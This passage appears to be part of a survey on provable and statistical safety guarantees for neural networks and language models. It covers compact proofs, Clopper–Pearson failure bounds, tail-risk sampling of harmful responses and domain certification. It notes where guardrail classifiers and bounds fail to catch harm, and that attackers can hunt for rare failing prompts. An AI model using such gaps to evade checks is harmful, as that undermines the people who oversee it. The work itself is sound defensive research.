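The networks that find the largest number have no MLP, the hardest part of a transformer to summarise. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) obtained a compact bound for an MLP in small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59 (so that 58 + 3 gives 2). They found that each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the neurons approximate an integral with a known value. The layer's error is then that of a numerical integration, which a program can bound in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

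*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. For each network, a program builds an idealised version that follows the explanation exactly. Symmetry lets the program check this version with a single run. It then counts the pairs for which the right answer leads by more than the real and idealised networks can differ, which is the same reasoning as a safety margin for a reduced model.

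The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but proved nothing for about half. Many networks in that half did not work as the explanation describes. A program based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network proved nothing for any of the networks.

People had to devise each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines an automatic procedure based on crosscoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that describe many layers with one shared list of features. The procedure carries an error bound from layer to layer, much like the bounds for stacked state-space layers. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, it gave meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but not for the whole network. Much of the error comes from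 several features acting on the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while increasing the crosscoder's reconstruction error by only about 20%. According to the paper, the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

Other researchers prove statements about larger models, but only for inputs close to a given one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider all versions of a sentence with words replaced by synonyms. For each layer, they bound how far an interpretable stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, can deviate from the part of the model it represents. Training the stand-in to lower this bound cut it by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. But of the 20 strongest features, only two or three could be proved to remain among the strongest for every version of the sentence.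 Their verifier cannot yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so they construct a new set at each layer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for all inputs within a bounded distance of one example.

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour might solve the problem of accumulating errors. The Alignment Research Center has taken this approach. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of wide networks from their weights, without running them on any inputs. So far this works for untrained networks, and an estimate would not rule out a rare failure.

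### Statistical bounds from repeated trials

A developer can also bound a failure rate without knowing anything about the network's internals. Suppose 3,000 independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. The developer can therefore report an upper bound of 0.1% with 95% confidence.

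This is a Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the statisticians who published the method in 1934. For x failures in n trials, the bound is the failure rate at which the chance of x or fewer failures is 5%. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to 0.16%. A two-sided interval also gives a lower bound and splits the 5% between its two ends, so with no failures in 3,000 trials its upper end is 0.12%.

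The usual interval, an estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the interval's width shrinks to zero as the observed failure rate approaches zero, so a test without failures would seem to prove perfect safety. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem but is often somewhat wider than necessary.

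Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many trials without a failure. Lowering the bound on the failure rate can take far more, because the number of trials is inversely proportional to the bound. At 95% confidence, a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

The bound is also wrong if the developer tests several versions of a system and reports only the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* corrects for this when choosing among instructions for a model that screens out attacks.

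The method in this 2026 paper divides the permitted chance of error equally among the candidates. With 20 candidates and an overall 5%, each gets 0.25%, and the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 trials without a failure doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model, a classifier that detects unsafe text, to check a response after each claim. If the text looks unsafe, the system deletes the latest claim and tries again. The paper then uses a set of sample prompts to calculate an upper bound on the remaining risk. But it defines risk by the guardrail model's own score, so any harm the model overlooks passes the filter and also counts as safe in the bound.

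### Bounds for a single prompt

A bound on the failure rate estimated from sampled prompts applies only to new prompts from the same source. If one prompt in 10,000 always causes a failure, the average failure rate is low, but an attacker who finds that prompt can cause a failure every time. A developer can instead bound the failure rate for a single prompt by sampling many responses to it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how likely language models are to respond harmfully to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples because it draws them from a copy of the model steered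 towards harmful text, then corrects for the steering. A response that is 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original counts for a thousandth. This gives estimates, not guaranteed bounds. They also found that harmless rewording can change a request's risk by orders of magnitude, so a result for one prompt is weak evidence about its paraphrases.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) proves lower bounds on the probability that a model's response to a prompt is harmful. It treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, with the model supplying the probability of each branch. Once a partial response is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far add up to a lower bound on the true probability.

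The tree is far too large to search completely, so the search is guided by the model's internal state. Comparing the average residual stream for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses gives a "harmful" direction, and the search explores branches that are probable and point in that direction. The proof doesn't depend on this direction meaning anything. If the direction is useless, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the lower bound is smaller, but still correct.

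In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for bomb ingredients, with harm defined by a list of forbidden words. After generating 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 in 10 million. Random sampling with the same budget produced only about 70 responses, none of them harmful, which gave a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. The lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous, since ten million such requests would produce about four harmful responses or more, but only the much weaker upper bound helps to show that a model is safe.

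### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain an upper bound that holds for every prompt, including ones written by attackers. Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model with a small guide model trained only on the permitted subject. The guide never sees the prompt. For each request, the system does the following:

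1. The capable model writes a response of N tokens.
2. The system divides the response's probability under the capable model by its probability under the guide.
3. If the ratio is at most 2^(k × N), where k is a chosen threshold, the user receives the response. Otherwise the system tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

An attempt can deliver a particular response only if the capable model's probability for it is at most 2^(k × N) times the guide's. With T attempts, it follows that

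probability of the response ≤ T × 2^(k × N) × (its probability under the guide)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt can push the probability above this bound. Suppose k is 5, T is 1, and the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic response a probability of 1/1,000. The bound is then (32/1,000)^20, or about 10^−30. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic response a probability of 1/10, the bound is above 1, so it has no effect.

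In a medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the capable model and a guide with 184 million parameters. They could bound the probability of each off-topic response in their test set at 10^−5 while wrongly rejecting 15% of medical responses. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the score fell from 73.4% without the filter to 66.7% with that bound, and to 47.7% with a bound of 10^−10.

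The bound applies to each response separately, not to off-topic responses as a group. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10^−9 for a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. Such a system handles about 315 million requests a year, so the bound limits any particular response to about 0.3 occurrences a year on average. But if 1,000 off-topic responses each had a probability of 10^−9, the system could produce about 300 of them a year. Harmful advice can be worded in far more than 1,000 ways, and Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds over all of them is not feasible.

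A response can also be on topic but unsafe. The guide evaluates only the response, not the question, so "once a year" may pass both as an answer about tax returns and as an answer to how often someone should shower. Emde and colleagues expect that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, which could matter a great deal in medical advice.

### What each guarantee covers

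| Approach | What it guarantees | Inputs | Duration | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced state with an invariant set | The hazard quantity stays within its limit | All permitted inputs | All future time | The error bound and the formula for the hazard |
| Compact proof | A minimum average accuracy | All inputs of a fixed length | One answer | The definition of a right answer |
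| Clopper–Pearson bound | A maximum failure rate, with stated confidence | One prompt, or prompts from the tested source | As long as the tested runs | The sampling and the judge of failures |
| Search of the response tree | A minimum probability of harm | One prompt | One response | The judge of harm |
| Domain certification | A maximum probability for each listed off-topic response | All prompts | One response | That the list represents what people want to prevent |

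The reduced-state row describes what a successful argument would provide, but nobody has yet made such an argument for a large language model. Developers can already use the statistical methods on any model they can sample.

### Whether any of them can replace an invariant

A compact proof can give a guarantee over any number of steps if it covers every input and the network's answers are themselves permitted inputs. Wu and colleagues proved 100% accuracy for at least one of their networks. Suppose this network combines a sequence of rearrangements one at a time, with each answer fed back in. Every answer is one of the 120 rearrangements the proof covers, so the network never makes a mistake, however long the sequence. If the proved accuracy were 99%, the network might fail on 144 of the 14,400 pairs, and a random sequence would reach one of them after about 100 steps on average.

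This argument does use a state, the result so far, which is compact, closed and readable because the task itself has those properties. No one knows of a similarly short summary for a conversation, and the text of a conversation keeps growing beyond any fixed input length.

Domain certification covers every prompt, so its bound applies after any conversation. But the permitted risk adds up over a long run, as it does with an imperfect world model. If a response has a probability of at most 10^−5 per turn, the bound on its total probability reaches 1 after 100,000 turns and no longer excludes anything. An operator could keep the total below a fixed limit by halving the permitted probability at every turn, but the system would soon reject almost every response.

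If an agent completes 3,000 test runs of 100 steps each without a failure, the tests bound its failure rate at 0.1% per 100-step run. They don't cover step 101, which may start from a situation that no test reached. If the operator restores the starting conditions after every 100 steps, the same bound applies to each new run, although the risk still adds up across runs. The agent's memory is easy to restore, but its environment may not be, for example if the agent has sent an email.
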